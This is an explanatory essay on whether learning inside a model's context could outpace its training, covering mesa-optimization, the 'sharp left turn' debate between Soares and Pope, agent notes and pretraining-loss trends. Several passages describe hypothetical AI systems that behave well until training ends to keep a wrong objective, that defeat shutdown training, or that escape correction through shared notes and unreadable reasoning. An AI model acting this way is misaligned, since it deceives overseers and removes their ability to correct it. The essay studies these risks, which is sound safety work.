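Byrnes also pointed out that language models had not, at the time, come up with useful new concepts in mathematics, despite their other achievements there. Since then, AI has solved some of the best-known problems in the field. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

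The proof is strong evidence against any broad claim that language models can't go far beyond the results in their training data. It is weaker evidence on whether a model can build on concepts missing from its weights. In the statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one Stepanov used for a related problem. The argument also relies on theta lifts, an established tool in number theory. The weights of a model trained on the mathematical literature would already encode both, and Byrnes never denied that models can combine known ideas in new ways.

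Alpöge also contributed a lot to the work. By his account, he combined two different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him and took dozens of steps that amazed him, such as proposing how long a chain of theta lifts the proof would need. The main new idea therefore seems to have come from both of them, and Alpöge's brain was changing as they worked.

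The proof's length may be a bigger problem for Byrnes than its originality. At 17 million lines, it probably contains thousands of new intermediate results that later steps depend on. If the weights stayed fixed, the system must have built a very deep stack of results using only text. But using a proved result is easier than understanding a new field. A model can apply a theorem given its assumptions and conclusion, and Lean rejects the step if the model gets it wrong. Byrnes raised this point about an earlier AI system for mathematics, noting that people made progress for centuries without such a checker, which most sciences still lack.

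It isn't known whether the weights stayed fixed while Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis. The timeline Mowshowitz reports runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Anthropic released a new version of its strongest public model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so more than one set of weights may have been involved. Even a change of model wouldn't show that the new weights had been trained on anything from the project.

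The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a clearer example of work accumulating in text. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) adds that dozens of agents did this with one internal research model. The short time and the single model suggest that the weights didn't change, though this is an inference. In a later run, 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced the result.

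These agents kept adding to a body of work too large for any single context window. But people had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the training data contained the concepts in that proof. The agents had to express known mathematics in a form that a computer could check, which is a huge task but doesn't require a new field. The linear algebra experiment would separate the ability to build on concepts from the ability to learn them, because the model would have to learn the concepts from its context before it could build anything with them.

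## Could an inner learner outpace the training that made it?

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem kept adding to their results for 11 days, apparently without any change to their weights. Some AI safety researchers worry that a learner inside an AI system could go further, gaining abilities faster than training can add them and faster than training can correct how the system uses them. They argue this partly from how training works and partly from a comparison with human evolution.

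### Optimizers inside optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard terms. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights with a low loss. The network it produces may also be one, for example if the network predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. The paper calls this second optimizer a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

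An inner learner is a broader category than a mesa-optimizer. A network that plays bandits by counting wins and losses learns within an episode, but it may not search for anything or represent a goal. Hubinger and colleagues consider the bandit experiments of Wang and colleagues and the RL² system of Duan and colleagues the closest existing work to mesa-optimization. Those experiments are good evidence that networks can learn quickly with fixed weights, but much weaker evidence that such networks have objectives of their own.

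A toy model in the same paper explains why training might produce an inner optimizer. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Outer training can apply P bits in total, and the environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. An inner optimizer that applies x bits in every situation costs the outer loop f(x) bits to build. The outer loop spreads its remaining bits over all N situations, so each one gets

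(P − f(x))/N + x

Outer training favours the x that makes this total largest. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x².

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without an inner optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

In a model by Hubinger and colleagues, an inner optimizer is hardly worth building when training covers ten situations, but it does all the optimization when training covers a thousand. They admit that the model makes questionable assumptions. Still, its main prediction, that more varied training favors inner optimizers, fits the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, whose networks learned new tasks in context only after training on thousands of others.

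The inner optimizer can also adjust to a new situation immediately, whereas gradient descent can change the network only after the network has acted.

### Why speed matters for alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and it would earn the same training rewards either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to go to red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

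Gradient descent can correct a mistake like this only after it happens, and only a little at a time. Meanwhile, an agent that learns quickly from its own experience might become much better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a possible race between a network's own learning and the weight updates that train it. Suppose the network has the wrong objective and can predict that training will change that objective if it misbehaves. It then has a reason to behave well until training ends. Whether it gets that far depends on whether it learns what training rewards before weight updates correct its objective. A memory that lasts from one episode to the next could let it build on earlier reasoning faster than the updates can align it. The updates might even make things worse by improving its planning until nobody detects its mistakes.

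They call this analysis speculative, and in 2019 they also described networks with memory across episodes as completely hypothetical. Agents now routinely save notes and read them in later sessions, which makes that part of the argument more relevant.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gave the best-known version of the worry in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that some AI system will eventually start working well far outside its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology without explicit training for its most skilled feats. At the same time, its good behaviour would prove shallow and stop generalizing. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

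He cites humans as a precedent for an inner learner outpacing the training that made it. People landed on the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Evolution selected for passing on genes through hunger, sexual desire and other instincts. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes.

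Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in games and simulations to follow goals written in English, accept being shut down and avoid side effects. All the tests go well, but then the system's abilities jump and the shutdown training stops working, because a system that can plan will see that a shutdown interferes with its goals. He expects abilities to generalize further than alignment because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, while nothing comparable moves a system's goals towards human ones.

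Soares says he is summarizing this position, not arguing for it. His essay is about how far abilities and goals generalize and does not discuss learning from context. The claim about speed comes from taking the comparison with evolution more literally. Evolution built human brains over millions of years, and then people went from stone tools to spacecraft while their genes hardly changed. If gradient descent corresponds to evolution and the learner inside the network to the brain, AI systems might do something similar.

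Hubinger and colleagues use the same comparison as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen, but they say it would not hold up under close scrutiny.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the comparison with evolution is uninformative about AI. Pope notes that most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn disappears when they die. Only their genes carry over, and natural selection changes those slightly in each generation. People also learn throughout their lives, but they pass on some of what they learn through teaching, imitation and writing.

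A conservative estimate, in his view, is that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. This gives

2 × 31.6 million seconds × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

Evolution takes one step per generation. If culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what a person learns, it still preserves the equivalent of about 126,000 updates in that time, so Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution.

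The calculation treats a brain update as equal to a generation of natural selection. Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more, but nobody has a good way to compare them. The conclusion allows for a large error, since culture would still be 126 times faster if it kept only one part in ten million.

On this account, brains had long been learning far faster than evolution, but almost all of that learning was lost. Human progress jumped once people could pass enough of it on, so the jump did not require a sudden improvement in the brain.

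Pope says AI training has no comparable waste. Gradient descent changes the network directly, so each step starts where the last one ended. To reproduce the human case, a developer would have to build an inner optimizer whose training objective ignored human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer optimizer, and let it run without supervision. Pope thinks this would be a terrible way to build AI, even for a developer who cared only about the AI's abilities.

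He supports this with examples of how developers spend computation. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, so tuning the design did not take millions of full training runs. The original MAML used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop than in its outer loop, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all the inner computation.

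Much of the disagreement is about which part of AI training corresponds to the brain. Hubinger and colleagues compare gradient descent to evolution, and whatever the network does with its activations to learning within a lifetime. Pope compares gradient descent to learning within a lifetime, because it is the process that turns experience into lasting abilities, and he compares evolution to the search for a good network design and training settings. His arithmetic explains human history well under either comparison. It rules out a similar jump in AI only if learning within a context is too weak or too short-lived to count as a second brain-like learner.

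Pope thinks very fast progress could come from AI systems that do AI research or collect new training data for themselves. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance.

### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in 2023 that these two processes closely resemble what humans did when they worked out how to train other people and created material to teach their children. If AI systems do the same, he considers that a sharp enough left turn. Pope answered that the resemblance is weak for AI research and moderate for training data. He also said that a sharp left turn requires both a sudden gain in generality and a failure of alignment, so fast progress alone does not qualify.

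Mowshowitz also argued that evolution is some evidence. If human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, we would probably worry less about AI. What actually happened should therefore make us worry at least a little more.

Pope's answer can be put in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimization causes sharp left turns. Seeing the human one multiplies the odds of G by

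P(human turn | G) / P(human turn | not G)

This ratio is large if the human turn would have been very unlikely without G. Suppose someone starts out 20% confident in G and thinks the human turn was certain with G but had only a 5% chance without it. The ratio is 20, and their confidence rises to 83%. Pope thinks the human turn would have happened even without G, because culture kept what people learned from being lost when they died. In that case the ratio is about 1, and confidence stays at 20%.

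Mowshowitz is right that the evidence has some weight unless the ratio is exactly 1. But Pope's specific mechanism explains the human case well, and anyone drawing a stronger conclusion from evolution has to show that this mechanism is not enough.

A commenter on Pope's essay objected that in-context learning is much faster than SGD, so an inner learner could accumulate knowledge on a much shorter timescale than the outer one. The inner learner would not need to be free of all supervision, only to learn so quickly that the weight updates came too late or to behave in ways that made them ineffective.

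Pope doubted the premise because he thought in-context learning and weight updates were comparable to within a factor of about ten and good at different things. Prompting seems faster because its effect is visible at once. He cited the 2022 study "Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning." He also argued that weight updates can teach a model a wider range of new skills. For instance, a language model is very bad at classifying images from examples in its prompt, but training can make it good at this.

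The experiments give each of them some support. In Chlon and Huang's test with a small transformer, fine-tuning needed eight times as many examples as the context window held before it matched in-context learning, which fits Pope's estimate. For reversed facts, the difference can't be expressed as a multiple, because additional ordinary fine-tuning did not help at all, although better training text did.

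*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a later review by Steven Byrnes, also presents the opposite case that alignment generalizes further than abilities. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, but he traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them.

### Does long reasoning bring back the second level?

Pope wrote his essay before developers began training models to reason at length. A later commenter asked whether very long reasoning on hard problems now nearly meets his conditions. A model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens on a problem, try several approaches and learn which fail. Training then rewards or penalises the final answer, and the system discards the reasoning.

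That resembles a lifetime of learning followed by one step of selection, but a reply to the comment points out two important differences. Natural selection has no access to what an animal saw or thought, while developers can train on the content of the reasoning as well as its result. The model also starts each problem with what it learned in pretraining, including a great deal about human values, and with the weight updates from earlier problems, rather than starting over like a newborn animal.

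The first difference depends on developers being able to read the reasoning. According to the same reply, developers will probably move eventually to internal representations that are more efficient than human language, which would make the reasoning harder to use for correction.

Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore has two levels, but it loses far less between them than evolution does. Saved notes reduce the loss further. *Prosaic Continual Learning* allows one token of notes for every 500 tokens of working space, whereas Pope assumed that culture keeps one part in 10,000. Tokens are a crude measure of knowledge, and most of the working text may be useless, but copying a file to the next agent loses nothing.

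### Four meanings of "outpace"

An inner learner could outpace its training by needing fewer examples for each task, changing more in a given amount of time or computation, reaching a higher final level of performance, or keeping its gains. A model can do one of these without the others. For example, a model that learns ten facts from ten sentences and loses them when the conversation ends is very sample-efficient, but it has made no lasting gain in ability. The alignment worry depends on the learner changing fast, reaching a high level of performance and having some way to keep its gains.

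The strongest evidence is for the claim that the inner learner needs fewer examples, at least compared with ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples or new facts. But that evidence doesn't count the data used in outer training, so it shows how fast a trained model can adapt, not that the inner learner is a better algorithm than the one that produced it.

### How much happens between weight updates

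An inner learner can use a new observation when it processes the next token, while gradient descent updates the weights only after a whole batch. A rough calculation, using assumed round numbers rather than any developer's figures, shows how large this difference can be.

Suppose each pretraining update uses 16 million tokens, divided into 2,000 documents of 8,000 tokens each. Suppose each update in reinforcement learning on long tasks uses 256 attempts of a million tokens each. The last row uses Pope's figures for people, with a population of 10,000.

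| Setting | Observations in one context or life, per outer step | Total per outer step |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8,000 | 16 million |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | 1 million | 256 million |
| Human evolution | 1.26 billion | 12.6 trillion |

The middle column matters most for an inner learner, because the contexts in a batch run separately and nothing learned in one is available to the others. By that measure, Pope's human figure is more than 150,000 times the figure for pretraining and about 1,300 times the figure for long tasks. At 50 tokens per second, a million-token attempt takes 5.6 hours, and a single agent would need about 290 days to process 1.26 billion tokens.

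Agents that share their results could reach that point much sooner. At the same speed per agent, 1,000 agents would process 1.26 billion tokens in seven hours. Anthropic has run that many agents with a shared database on Fermat's Last Theorem. But each agent could read only a tiny part of what the others wrote, so the group would learn much less than 1.26 billion tokens' worth.

These numbers count opportunities to learn. Many of the tokens in a long attempt are the agent's own writing, and in several experiments models stopped improving long before their context was full. A token is also very different from a brain update, so the comparison with people is only rough.

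Moving from pretraining to long tasks also reduces the feedback to the outer loop. In pretraining, the loss scores all 16 million predictions. If each long attempt is marked only as a success or failure, an update based on 256 attempts gets at most 256 bits from the rewards, or one bit per million tokens. Meanwhile, the inner learner has over a hundred times as much to learn from in each context.

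Pope answers this kind of concern by arguing that developers can choose the ratio. They can shorten the tasks, score intermediate steps or stop an attempt that looks wrong, whereas evolution could never intervene in a person's life. This works during training, but once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. An agent that keeps notes could therefore learn for weeks or months without any weight updates to correct it. During that time, correction would have to come from monitoring, access limits and edits to the notes.

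We have no common unit for comparing how much in-context learning and weight updates change a model's behavior. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent adapted within a few short attempts, but only to one task at a time. A single pretraining update can slightly improve predictions on every subject in the batch.

Computation does not settle the matter either, because which method needs less of it depends on how many questions the model will answer.

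### Ceilings and lasting gains

The results so far mostly suggest that the inner learner does not have a higher performance ceiling. In-context learning often levelled off while fine-tuning kept improving, and the transformer in Algorithm Distillation finished slightly below the algorithm it imitated. The Adaptive Agent kept improving for longer only after its developers changed its outer training and its memory, so in that case the outer loop limited how far the inner learner could improve.

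The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not settle whether an inner learner could outpace the training that made it, because the models' weights already held the main concepts. Without a result from Byrnes's textbook test, we do not know how much the strongest current models can learn in context.

Gains made in context do not last by themselves, but a developer can preserve them by training them into the weights, for example with context distillation. The developer can then test the new weights before anyone uses them. Since these gains last only because of further training, it is harder to say that the inner learner has outpaced training.

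Notes are a different case because they preserve what an agent has learned without updating its weights. They are also the closest thing in current systems to the memory across episodes that Hubinger and colleagues described. People can read and delete notes written in ordinary language, whereas evolution had no comparable control over human culture. But if thousands of agents wrote to a shared database, it would be impractical for people to read everything, and an instruction that looks harmless on its own could still change how later agents behave.

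### The outer process is speeding up too

An inner learner would have to outpace pretraining, which has recently improved much faster than before. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in AI mostly comes from training better predictors of text, and that developers should use pretraining loss to agree on shared safety standards.

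METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

If the loss uses natural logarithms, a fall of 0.022 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by 1.02, and a fall of 0.156 multiplies it by 1.17. A model that typically gave the correct token a probability of 50% would rise to 51% after a year at the old rate and to 58% after a year at the new one.

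The data come from one company and a fixed sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample is small and that the models do not all divide text into tokens the same way, which may affect the comparison. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it himself.

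Even if the acceleration is real, its cause is uncertain. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a forum user, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and a larger supply of computing power took effect at nearly the same time. OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the acceleration is mostly a delayed gain and may not last.

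Better training data can also make pretraining more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They worked at a much smaller scale than frontier developers and used fairly easy benchmarks. Still, the result suggests that the speed of the outer process depends heavily on the training data, as well as on the gradient descent algorithm.

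The loss data do not show that weight updates are catching up with in-context learning. The curve shows loss over calendar time, and the newer models may have used more data and computation, so it does not measure how much a model learns from each example. Lower loss could also come from more knowledge stored in the weights, faster learning from earlier text in the same context, or both. Comparing the loss at the beginning of a document with the loss further in would help separate the two.

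Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). According to Mowshowitz, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the later model was far more capable.

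Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress on three of four capability metrics had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models. A Swedish news item, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that the more recent break in the loss does not appear in two capability indices. It also describes METR's tentative suggestion that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, one model could benefit much more from long reasoning than another with the same pretraining loss.

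This matters for the safety limits OpenAI has proposed. As Kaplan describes them, each developer would commit not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Lorica reports the concern that this would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A limit on pretraining loss would also not cover what an agent learns after release from its context or notes, because none of that changes the base model's loss.
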